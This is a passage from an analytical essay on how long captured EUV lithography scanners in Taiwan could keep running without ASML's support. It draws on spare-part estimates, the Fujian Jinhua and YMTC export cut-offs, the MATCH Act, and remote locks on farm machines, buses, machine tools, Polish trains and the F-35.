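| Collector, 231 days (one trillion pulses, a goal) | 116 days | 162 days | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |

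On these figures, droplet generators are the scarcest part, so they would limit ten scanners to five to seven months of operation, no matter how good the collectors were.

Ten scanners could make a lot of chips. They could supply about 1,250 finished wafers a day if each scanner made 2,500 exposures a day, the peak rate in Chen's notes, and each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures. That assumes the scanners have little downtime and everything else in the fab works.

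The formula is crude and can overestimate or underestimate how long the scanners will run. It assumes that the part wears out steadily, which fits a collector. But some droplet generators may fail at random, perhaps because a nozzle clogs. If a part fails purely at random, an old one that still works has as much life left, on average, as a new one. The N/2 in the formula then becomes N, and ten scanners with 20 spares could run for 350 days instead of 204. Engineers might also learn to clean or rebuild a droplet generator, which looks far easier than making a mirror. The people behind China's reported EUV prototype might be able to help.

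However, the formula assumes that every part fits every machine. Taiwan has several scanner models, and an NXE:3800E probably can't use an older model's droplet generator. Engineers would have to apply the formula separately to each model, and surplus parts from one would not help another. Each transfer also takes working time and may damage the part.

Stripping scanners for spares works very well for parts that rarely fail. Stripping 90 scanners provides 90 copies of every circuit board, pump and sensor for the other ten. It doesn't help with a fault that all the machines share, such as an expired software licence.

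### What ASML's sites in Taiwan would add

The most useful thing in ASML's Taiwanese buildings might be the means to repair worn parts. The company reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, and it is repairing more of them close to the customer. It does not list which parts it can repair in Taiwan. If a workshop there could make half of the worn collectors as good as new, a hundred scanners with 20 spares could run for 88 days instead of 32.

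Cleaning a collector is difficult, however. *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) warns that scraping off a firmly stuck drop of tin can remove some of the mirror's coating. Chemical cleaning usually requires taking the module apart and reassembling it, which takes a long time. The paper investigates a gentler method that cools the tin until its crystal structure changes and the metal crumbles. An occupier could read the published research but would probably ruin some mirrors while learning to clean them.

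ASML's warehouses would add spares, though perhaps not very many. To deliver parts the next day, ASML needs enough stock for normal repairs, which it can refill by air. An invasion would stop those flights. A month's supply of droplet generators for a hundred scanners would be about a hundred units, five times the guess in the table, but ASML has little reason to keep several months' worth of expensive parts on one island.

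The training centre in Taoyuan offers hands-on training, so it probably has manuals, tools and real modules. More importantly, many of the people it has trained live nearby. ASML also offers documents and software tools through an online customer portal. It could close the portal within minutes, but it could not recall copies that engineers had already downloaded.

### Why estimates run from days to years

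Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the machines would "quickly" stop working without ASML's spare parts, while ASML expects a service life of more than 20 years. These claims are compatible because ASML's figure is for machines with a steady supply of parts and engineers.

The shortest estimates apply to a single machine with a fault that nobody on site understands. Such a fault can occur on the first day. In 2020, a team in Taiwan needed an expert in San Diego to solve a pressure problem. Estimates of a few weeks apply to a whole fleet running at full speed, since the first droplet generators and collectors would need replacing by then. Estimates of many months assume that an occupier runs a tenth of the machines and strips the others for parts. To keep going for several years, the occupier would also have to repair or copy the parts that wear out, or accept having only a handful of slow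 machines.

Much of the remaining difference depends on who runs the machines. The calculations above assume engineers who can swap a collector in hours and find a fault from error reports. If most of TSMC's engineers fled or refused to work, their replacements would have to learn on machines they had never used, and the first serious faults might end production within days.

AI might make up for some of the missing experts. ASML expects AI to improve the diagnostics its support staff use, and an occupier could give an AI system the manuals and years of error reports from a hundred machines. This would help engineers find faults, but they would still need the replacement parts and the skill to install them.

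If the scanners are captured intact and most of the engineers cooperate, the most plausible outcome is that output falls steeply within one to three months and a much smaller fleet then keeps running for most of a year, perhaps longer. So "quickly" fairly describes the drop from TSMC's current output, but not the time until the last scanner stops.

### Restarting after staff have disabled the machines

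All of this changes if TSMC's or ASML's staff disable the scanners before they leave. The restart time would then depend mainly on whether they had erased software or data, or damaged hardware.

Erased software is the easiest loss to repair, perhaps within days, if a complete backup survives. To make the loss permanent, staff would have to destroy or remove every copy, including those at TSMC's other sites and on ASML's premises in Taiwan.

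Losing a scanner's calibration data, with no backup, would be worse. Engineers would have to measure the values again, as they do for many of them when they install a new scanner. According to ASML, its recent immersion scanners reach stable production within about three weeks of installation. But those are simpler machines, installed by ASML's engineers from modules that had already passed factory tests, so recalibrating an EUV scanner without ASML would probably take months. Some values may be impossible to recover in a fab. ASML tested the wafer stage of its High NA machine in the Netherlands, the mask stage in Connecticut and the light source in San Diego before assembly, and an occupier would have none of that test equipment.

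Physical damage to the optics could disable a scanner permanently. A ruined collector can be replaced as long as other scanners have usable ones. But only Zeiss makes the projection mirrors, and they are supposed to last as long as the machine, so a scanner that lost them would be useful only for its other parts.

For that reason, disabling most of the scanners might achieve less than it seems. Suppose the staff ruined the projection mirrors in 80 out of 100 machines before running out of time. The occupier would have 20 working scanners and could take parts from the intact light sources in the other 80. Assuming 20 spare droplet generators and the same 29-day lifetime as before, the 20 scanners could run for about 100 days, five times as long as the whole fleet could have run at full strength.

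## Chip tools that lost their maker's support

No chipmaker seems to have had to run an EUV scanner without ASML's help, so nobody can check estimates of how long one would keep working. But foreign toolmakers have twice pulled their engineers out of a large Chinese chip company within days: Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and Yangtze Memory in 2022. Jinhua was about to stop production five months later, but Yangtze Memory has become the world's third-largest supplier of flash memory.

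### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company in southeastern China, built a $6 billion plant to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. By October 2018 it had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was months away from its deadline to start full production, set at 60,000 wafers a month. Then the US Justice Department accused it of stealing American technology, and the Commerce Department banned exports to it.

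Applied Materials' staff packed up on the day of the ban, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), and two other American toolmakers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers too. Although the ban was American, the Dutch company ASML also pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Few of the foreign engineers told their Jinhua colleagues before flying out.

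New equipment stopped arriving and the expansion halted. It is less clear whether the pilot line kept running. Bloomberg described silent factories but also reported that Jinhua meant to keep producing, that the Chinese toolmaker Naura was still delivering, and that trucks were bringing in chemicals for testing. SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018) describes the same conflict between press reports of a complete shutdown and industry sources who said the line was still running.

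Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cites a Financial Times report that Jinhua was due to stop production by March 2019 because it was running out of imported materials. By then, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers from UMC, its Taiwanese technology partner, had gone home. A lack of materials and expertise seems to have stopped the pilot line before any machine wore out. It is unclear whether or when the line restarted.

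An American court cleared Jinhua of economic espionage in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024). The toolmakers had left more than five years earlier. Toolmakers can in principle restore service, but a company that has lost its partner and its engineers may have little work left to resume.

### Yangtze Memory, 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in Wuhan makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced fabs there without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing staff from Chinese plants on 12 October, according to Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. KLA and Lam pulled dozens of support staff out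 of YMTC and paused upgrades to their tools there, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*.

These companies mainly make tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* added ASML to the list of firms whose employees could no longer help. That is probably too broad, because the rule on people applied to "US persons", and most of ASML's engineers are not American.

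Tom's Hardware expected YMTC to shrink eventually if its own staff could not repair the tools. In December the US government put the company on its Entity List, and TrendForce warned that it might leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024, according to AleksandarK's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024*.

It did the opposite. In the second quarter of 2026 YMTC shipped 16.5 percent of the world's NAND, behind only Samsung and SK hynix. These are figures from Counterpoint, a market research firm, in an article by 권 (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*. (By revenue it was only fifth, because it sells fewer of the expensive products that companies buy for their servers.)

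Several things helped it through:

- It had spare parts. A person familiar with the withdrawal told reporters that YMTC could probably keep some lines going on stockpiled components, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*.
- It had new parts made. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes YMTC working with Chinese toolmakers to replace components in its Lam machines. One was the electrostatic chuck, which holds a wafer in place during etching. YMTC also looked for foreign companies outside the United States to maintain its equipment, and it had just received $7 billion from state-backed investors.
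- Some American supplies came back. About six months after the new rules, the US government clarified them and KLA said it could resume some shipments it had stopped, according to Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls* (2023). KLA did not name the customers, so YMTC may not have been one of them.
- It changed its product. YMTC makes the memory cells and the circuits that control them on separate wafers and then bonds the two together. This has helped it to stack more layers of cells using equipment it already had.

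Making flash memory helped YMTC. A flash maker can store more data by adding layers, without printing finer patterns, so YMTC depended less on the newest lithography machines than TSMC does. The cut-off was also partial. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reported that YMTC still relied on ASML and Lam for key tools that year. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company now plans to buy up to 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers. But four years after the engineers left, its advanced flash still depends on foreign tools, as *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) points out.

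YMTC's survival therefore shows that a rich, experienced chipmaker with spare parts can adapt when some of its toolmakers leave. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if all of them left permanently.

### Immersion scanners and the MATCH Act

China's immersion scanners may soon provide a better test. These are the most advanced DUV machines, and they print through a film of water. @lithos_graphein estimates that the 350 or so in China are worth over $25 billion, or about $71 million each.

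ASML still services them, within the limits of Dutch and American export rules. *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) explains that exports of new immersion scanners are also only partly restricted.

It is hard to tell from public reports how well anyone other than ASML can repair an immersion scanner. YMTC's replacement parts are the best-documented parallel, but a chuck for an etching machine is far simpler than a scanner's lens or wafer stage. Second-hand components and home-made upgrades could help a fab maintain or improve old scanners, but someone would still have to calibrate them to within a few nanometres.

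The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would take away ASML's help. Four US senators introduced it on 13 April 2026, and their text, U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient volume, and the factories to which the controls apply. All immersion scanners go on the list. The factories include any advanced fab that a Chinese company owns or operates.
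2. The two departments press allied governments to require licences for exporting and servicing such equipment, and to refuse them.
3. After 150 days, they certify whether each ally has done enough. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If an ally has not complied, Washington imposes the restrictions itself, including on the ally's own companies.

The definition of servicing covers both remote and in-person work, including calibration, repairs, software updates, training, troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands could not lawfully explain an error message to a technician in Shanghai without a licence, which the government would normally refuse. The U.S. House bill, as introduced, also asks allies to control servicing.

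ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the clause on existing equipment critical. A servicing ban threatens all the scanners China already has, while a sales ban only limits how many it can add. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), confirmed in May that companies might have to stop supporting machines they had already delivered, depending on the final rules and exceptions. China might retaliate. In June Sjoerdsma (2026) described a Chinese decree that provides for a list of foreign organisations and people who help enforce such laws, but he would not speculate on how Beijing might use it.

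The bill is not yet law. In July the Senate moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But by 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego had warned that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be postponed until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop the act.

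If Congress passed the bill by the end of December, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. Chinese fabs could spend those months stockpiling parts. The senators foresaw this, since an extension requires the government to report what it has done to prevent stockpiling.

### Would the scanners decay or teach China to copy them?

Supporters of a servicing ban expect the scanners' parts to wear out and their calibration to drift with nobody from ASML to fix them, so that the fabs make fewer working chips each month. A person familiar with YMTC's position made the same prediction about its etching and deposition tools, telling the South China Morning Post that poor maintenance and missing parts would gradually reduce yields. YMTC avoided that outcome, or at least kept it from hurting sales, by finding other parts.

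@lithos_graphein forecasts nearly the reverse, arguing that the MATCH Act would "unlock" lithography for China. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Building a good scanner is not enough to sell it. Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, but even Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs.
2. A Chinese toolmaker has the same problem as long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML and rely on its support.
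3. If ASML had to walk away, the fabs would turn to a local company, which the article names as Shanghai Aishengna. It could service 350 scanners and take them apart piece by piece.
4. It would also gain access to the machine data that the fabs cannot see and that ASML uses to improve its designs.
5. With both, the company could eventually build an immersion scanner that fabs would want, and export controls would no longer matter.

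The third step is the most convincing. A fab that depends on ASML has a strong reason not to let a competitor dismantle its scanners, and a ban would remove that reason. YMTC turned to Chinese suppliers for parts after its American ones left. ASML makes a similar prediction about the bill, calling it a terrible idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to the news portal 凤凰网. (ASML would of course also lose a lot of Chinese business.)

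The step about data is harder to assess. If the fabs can't see the data today, the new service company might not be able to either, because the files may be encrypted or meaningless without ASML's analysis software. AI would probably help to decode them. But even a readable record shows how a lens or a stage behaves in use, and only part of how to make one. Temperature readings from a hundred lenses would be far more useful to a company that already polishes good lenses.

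The article's prediction that a servicing ban would help China is also in tension with its account of China's record. @lithos_graphein writes that Chinese attempts at advanced lithography have been failing for nearly two decades, and rejects estimates that China will make its own restricted immersion scanners by 2030. ASML machines have been in Chinese fabs for much of that time, so being near them was evidently not enough. A servicing ban would change this only if what China lacks is mainly customers, permission to dismantle the machines, and data. If it instead lacks precision optics and long experience of making everything work together, the ban would help much less than the article predicts.

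Chinese toolmakers are already gaining customers. YMTC set its 70 percent target while the MATCH Act was still a proposal. A ban would speed up this shift, so only part of any progress China made afterwards would be due to the ban.

The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if they describe different periods. Chinese fabs would probably lose output in the first year or two, as their spare parts ran down and new repair teams made expensive mistakes. The teams would also learn a good deal from those mistakes. How much they learned relative to the output lost would depend on how fast the scanners failed. ASML knows the failure rate but has no reason to publish it.

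### What a Chinese EUV prototype adds

China has already tried to copy the most difficult kind of chip tool. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers at a Chinese laboratory had helped build a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering older machines and studying their components. If that is right, people in China can get ASML parts and learn from them, and some of those people have worked on ASML's own machines.

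A prototype can succeed by working for an afternoon, but it is still far from a production scanner, which has to stay fast and precise for most of the year.

In July 2026, Gilli and colleagues wrote that physical access to a machine could help engineers learn faster about individual components and subsystems, and would reveal some of the choices behind the overall design. But it would not teach them how to integrate thousands of interdependent processes, which ASML learned by trial and error.

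The limits on reverse engineering matter more for copying a scanner than for keeping one running. An occupier of Taiwan would already have the scanners installed. It would need to swap a droplet generator, correct a drifting stage or make a substitute for a failed sensor, and physical access helps most with component-level problems like these. Any engineers who have built even a crude working EUV light source would be very useful. So these limits are a good reason to doubt that one smuggled scanner would give China an EUV industry, but only a modest reason to expect a captured fleet to fail quickly.

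### From Chinese fabs to captured ones

Immersion scanners in China and EUV scanners in an occupied Taiwan differ in ways that mostly favour the Chinese fabs.

| | Immersion scanners in China | EUV scanners in occupied Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How they make light | A gas laser | A laser that hits droplets of tin in a near-vacuum |
| How many there are | About 350 | More than 100 |
| Who knows them | Engineers at the fabs, plus ASML's staff in China | TSMC's engineers and ASML's local staff, if they stay |
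| Chance to stockpile parts | Years of warning, and legal purchases | Only what is on the island, since China cannot legally buy EUV parts |
| Help from mainland toolmakers | Long experience with DUV tools | One reported prototype |

The Chinese fabs' biggest advantage over an occupier is time. YMTC could look for new suppliers while it still had money, staff, customers and some foreign tools. An occupier would lose most of those at once, during a war, while depending on parts that wear out in weeks. ASML's employees in China, who have no EUV training, would be little help. Even so, YMTC's case is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of collapse, because analysts in 2022 knew which tools the company depended on and still badly underestimated how well it would cope.

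Jinhua is a closer match in one respect, because imported materials were running out there before the machines had worn out. A captured TSMC fab would face the same problem with photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, most of which comes from Japan according to @lithos_graphein. Keeping ten scanners running through the year would do an occupier little good if the photoresist ran out after three months. Estimates based only on scanner parts, like those for droplet generators and collectors, may therefore overstate how long the fab could keep running.

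The withdrawals also provide weak evidence about the remote shut-off. The toolmakers withdrew their engineers from Jinhua and YMTC, and the published accounts include no report of anyone disabling a machine remotely. YMTC's tools evidently kept working without those engineers, which fits a fail-open design. But none of the tools was an EUV scanner, and the toolmakers were complying with export rules that did not require them to break anything. They also had other Chinese customers to reassure, and they might behave differently if an army had seized the fab.

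The Jinhua case shows how fast service can be withdrawn. ASML left within days, in peacetime, because of another country's law. The U.S. Senate bill, as introduced, would let Washington block exports to any advanced fab that a Chinese company operates, which would include a captured TSMC plant in Taiwan. But the bill's power to restrict servicing by an uncooperative ally's companies applies only to fabs "located in a country of concern", such as China. To use that clause in Taiwan, the US government might have to treat the island as part of China, which it would be very reluctant to do during an invasion. It would probably rely on its existing export powers instead, and ASML would be unlikely to wait for the paperwork before bringing its people home.

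## Remote locks on other machines, and how they held up

The toolmakers that left Jinhua and YMTC seem not to have locked any machines when they left. Makers of some other expensive equipment do build in locks, and thieves, smugglers and hired hackers have tested a few of them.

### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the southern Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022 and emptied a John Deere dealership there over several weeks. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister, reports that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some were taken to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. A contact in Melitopol told the reporters that when the combine harvesters reached Chechnya, the thieves could not start them because someone had locked them remotely.

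Most of the story comes from that one contact, whom CNN did not name. The German broadcaster DW adds some support, reporting that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also stolen, commented under the dealer's Facebook post about the thefts that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working. But Väderstad doesn't make the John Deere harvesters, and no outsider seems to have inspected one in Chechnya.

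It is also unclear who sent the command. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) credits "unidentified Ukrainians" in one place and the dealer in another, and quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks it was Deere. The article attributes the lock to a system that lets only technicians with special codes work on a machine's internal network. That system would make a locked harvester hard to repair, but it does not explain how someone far away kept it from starting.

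A remote lock needs a connection, and these machines evidently still had one, since their GPS units reported their position all the way to a village in Chechnya. The thieves apparently hadn't thought to disconnect them. An army that seized a fab after years of headlines about a kill switch would be more careful.

Nobody seems to have reported whether the thieves got past the lock. CNN's contact said they had found consultants in Russia to work on a bypass. The consultants may have had a head start, because American farmers, whom Deere locked out of their own tractors' software, had already been buying cracked Deere software from Ukraine, including diagnostic programs. Those tools were worth making because many farmers wanted them, but EUV scanners have only a handful of owners, so an occupier could not expect to find similar tools for sale.

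### A Chinese bus inside a Norwegian mountain

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested how much remote access manufacturers have to the buses they make. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. Bus-News reported that the site was in Sandvika, near Oslo.

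Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong can access its bus's control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong uses this access for software updates and diagnostics, but Ruter concluded that the company could in theory also stop the bus or make it unusable. According to ScandAsia, the Dutch bus cannot receive updates over the air, and changing its software requires a physical connection.

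Fortune (2025) carried a news agency story saying that the test of the buses showed Yutong "could remotely turn them off". Ruter's own account is more cautious and does not describe anyone stopping a bus remotely or finding a command to do so. Ruter found a route to a critical system and inferred what the manufacturer could do with it, much as Richard Gordon inferred from ASML's remote updates that the company could shut machines off remotely.

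Yutong denies that it can control its buses remotely. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it updates the buses only with the operator's approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the driving controls. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding, unless Yutong's access to the power system only lets it read data.

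The investigators also considered removing the SIM card, but concluded that although this would block remote deactivation, it would also disable other connected services the buses need, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Ruter settled on a compromise. The bus has only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can easily cut it off. Ruter is also adding a mechanism that holds back incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus.

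TSMC could likewise hold and examine ASML's updates. Holding each one for a day would hardly disturb maintenance, but it could defeat a shut-off that ASML sent as an update when the invasion began. Examining the updates would be much harder than on a bus. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure, and a scanner, with dozens of networked processors, is already much more integrated than those buses would be.

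### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal to within about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre). Weapons factories need them, so governments restrict their export, and some Japanese makers fit a lock that stops a machine if its owner moves it without permission. Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs* traces the practice to 2001, when Marubeni Citizen-Cincom put motion detectors on machines bound for other Asian countries.

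Yamazaki Mazak announced a similar lock for all its new machines in 2007. After every move, someone has to enter a new passcode that only the company can issue, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). DMG MORI, a German-Japanese maker, goes further and sends an employee to the site. DMG MORI's *Export Control* says that staff first register the site's GPS position and the name of the employee who will visit. The employee then takes a second reading beside the machine, which stays locked unless the two positions match.

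These locks are fail-closed and need no network connection to the maker. When a sensor stops the machine, it stays stopped until the maker authorizes a restart with a code or a visit. The locks show that manufacturers can sell expensive production equipment with a built-in lock and tell customers about it. Mazak's American president, Brian Papke, admitted that some buyers might be reluctant, but the company made no exceptions.

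That weakens the argument that no chipmaker would accept a lock in a scanner. However, a relocation lock is little burden to an honest factory, which seldom moves its machines, while a remote shut-off could stop TSMC's production at any time.

*Digitizing Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses building tracking and kill switches into sensitive exports and considers chipmaking equipment a good candidate. It suggests that a manufacturer might agree to this only if it could not otherwise get an export licence and no foreign competitor sold an equivalent machine without these features. ASML has no competitor in EUV, so the second condition holds. It is not publicly known whether any government has made a shut-off a condition of ASML's licences.

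Nobody seems to have published a way to bypass the relocation locks. Russia's arms industry has mostly not needed one, because it has so many machines without locks. Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, and about 80 percent probably arrived before the full-scale invasion, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). DMG MORI made its lock standard worldwide only on 1 January 2024 and cannot track older machines that lack it, the company says in Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia’s Defense Industry*.

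Another Japanese maker, Tsugami, lost track of more than 300 machines after selling them to seven Chinese companies. About 30 have turned up in Russia. The Kyiv Independent reports that Tsugami cannot disable them remotely, so the Japanese government ordered it to stop supporting them. A government that wanted to stop captured scanners from working might likewise have to resort to withdrawing service.

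Russian engineers are also trying to replace the control system, the part of the machine that would contain a lock. Steblivskyi and Liemienov's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* cites internal documents showing that companies in the Almaz-Antey arms group are developing spare parts for Western machine tools and plan to replace their control systems. In May 2026 a former DMG MORI plant in Ulyanovsk, now under Russian state control, exhibited copies of two Western models fitted with a Russian control system. But Russian manufacturers still seem to prefer controls from the Japanese company Fanuc, partly because more people know how to use them.

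Replacing the controls of an EUV scanner would be a far bigger job, because the scanner must align a chip's layers to within about a nanometre.

A relocation lock might never trigger in an occupied fab, because the occupier would run the scanners where they stand. However, the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) shows a warning plate for a relocation lock that also acts when vibration exceeds a set limit. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and bombs would shake a fab too. A scanner with a vibration sensor of this kind could lock during an invasion and need ASML's permission to restart, but there is no public evidence that any EUV scanner has one.

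### Polish trains with a hidden lock

In 2022 several Impuls trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways in Poland would not start. SPS, an independent company that maintained them, could not find the fault and faced a penalty of several thousand zloty for each day's delay. It hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group. They got the trains working after studying the software for two months, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, an article by Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE. The first train ran just before the railway could have cancelled SPS's contract, RAILTARGET reports, and the hackers then spent several more months finding out why the trains had stopped.

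Dragon Sector found the GPS coordinates of repair workshops in the trains' code. It concluded that the software locks a train when it is in an independent workshop or after it has travelled a million kilometres, according to Rollingstock World. The manufacturer, Newag, denies sabotaging its trains and attributes the stoppages to a "safety system", but RAILTARGET notes that the 20,000 pages of production documentation do not mention one. A list of workshops also has no obvious safety purpose. Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector for €1.37 million, alleging defamation and copyright infringement, and Polish prosecutors and competition authorities took up the case.

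If the hackers are right, the lock needed no command from Newag, because the train's position or mileage could trigger it. The railway did not know about the lock until it triggered, so the lack of reports of a long timer in EUV scanners is weaker evidence against one than it might seem. TSMC probably examines its scanners more thoroughly than a regional railway examines its trains, but it would have far more code to check.

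Newag demanded that the railway take the repaired trains out of service, saying they had been "hacked" and might be unsafe, 404 Media reported. Yet Newag concedes in its lawsuit that the hackers did not modify the software in the on-board controllers, according to mjd.id.au (2024), so they must have released the lock without rewriting the program. A scanner that refuses to run altered software would be no better protected against this method, which leaves the software unaltered.

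Three hackers unlocked the train in two months, without the AI tools that now speed up such work. An occupying government could assign far more people to unlocking a scanner. But the hackers knew they had succeeded when the train moved, while a scanner that starts again may still produce unusable chips.

### The F-35 and dependence without a switch

In early 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies. On 18 March the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the programme for the Pentagon, replied that "there is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense (2025) and an article on Lockheed Martin's website. The Swiss defence ministry had already said that nobody could block its jets by interfering with their electronics from outside.

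TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a switch either, but argued that Washington can cripple the jets without one, since operators share a worldwide pool of spare parts. Xataka On also cited dependence on maintenance and proprietary software, and concluded that no country can fully operate the F-35 without constant American support.

The Program Office answered that well-established agreements give every operator what it needs to keep flying. Those agreements depend on the government behind them, which some buyers had begun to doubt. Gizmodo reported that Canada's prime minister was reviewing his country's order and that Portugal's defence minister had voiced similar doubts, though neither mentioned a kill switch.

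A switch could ground a fleet of fighters on the first morning of a war, while a fleet that had only lost its support could still fly for a time, perhaps long enough to affect the war. Gizmodo's headline therefore goes too far in saying that the jet's software demands "amount to the same thing" as a switch. The difference is smaller for a chip fab, because chips take months to make and a few more weeks of working scanners would not help an occupier much.

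The Pentagon had to reassure its buyers whether or not a switch existed, so its denial is weak evidence that there wasn't one. But ASML seems never to have issued a similar denial about its scanners, even though its customers have at least as much reason to worry.

### How far the comparison reaches

The table compares these cases with an EUV scanner. The entries about running a machine without its maker are rough judgements, and they assume that someone has already got past any lock.

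| Machine | Does the lock need a signal from outside? | Can the machine work for long without its maker? | Has anyone overcome the lock? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John Deere harvesters | Yes | Probably, with second-hand parts and cracked software | Unknown; the thieves' consultants were trying |
| Yutong bus | Yes, if Yutong can stop it at all | Probably, though losing connected services would be a nuisance | Nobody is known to have used one; removing the SIM card would block it |
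| Japanese machine tools | No; a motion sensor triggers it | Yes; Russian plants still use Western machines | No published case; Russia mostly uses machines without the lock |
| Newag trains | No command; position or mileage triggers it | Yes, in an independent workshop | Yes, Dragon Sector, in about two months |
| F-35 | Officials deny that there is a lock | Not fully, according to critics | No known lock to overcome |
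| EUV scanner | Unknown | A full fleet for weeks to a few months; a small part of it for most of a year | No publicly demonstrated lock |

Disconnecting the machine early enough would defeat the locks on the harvesters and the bus, but not those on the machine tools and trains. An engineer who wanted a scanner to stop after an invader had disconnected it would therefore copy the second kind, but the trigger would be hard to choose. The scanner's sensors would have no obvious way to recognise an occupation, because the fab would not have moved or, unless bombs had fallen nearby, been shaken. ASML would stop giving its approval, however, so the lock would have to be some form of expiring permission, which could count days or exposed wafers.

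The cases in the table are a biased sample, because people hear about a lock only when its maker advertises it, somebody uses it or an investigator finds it. The cases can show that such locks are technically ordinary, but not how common they are or whether ASML has built one.

The harvester and train cases are also a poor guide to what happens after someone removes the lock. Harvesters and trains are useful as soon as they run, they need far less calibration than a scanner, and mechanics can buy or copy many of their parts. An occupier who unlocked an EUV scanner would still have to keep its overlay within a nanometre or two and find replacement droplet generators and collectors. The F-35 is a better comparison in this respect, although air forces have other fighters they can fly.

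A lock would not necessarily shorten a captured scanner's working life, however, because the droplet generator and collector hardly wear while the machine is idle. If a lock stopped all of Taiwan's scanners and engineers needed two months to undo it, as they did with the trains, production would be delayed by two months. The engineers could still strip most of the fleet for parts and run ten scanners for five to seven months, as long as the droplet generators would have lasted without the lock. The outcome would be worse if the abrupt stop damaged something or the people who knew how to run the machines left in the meantime.
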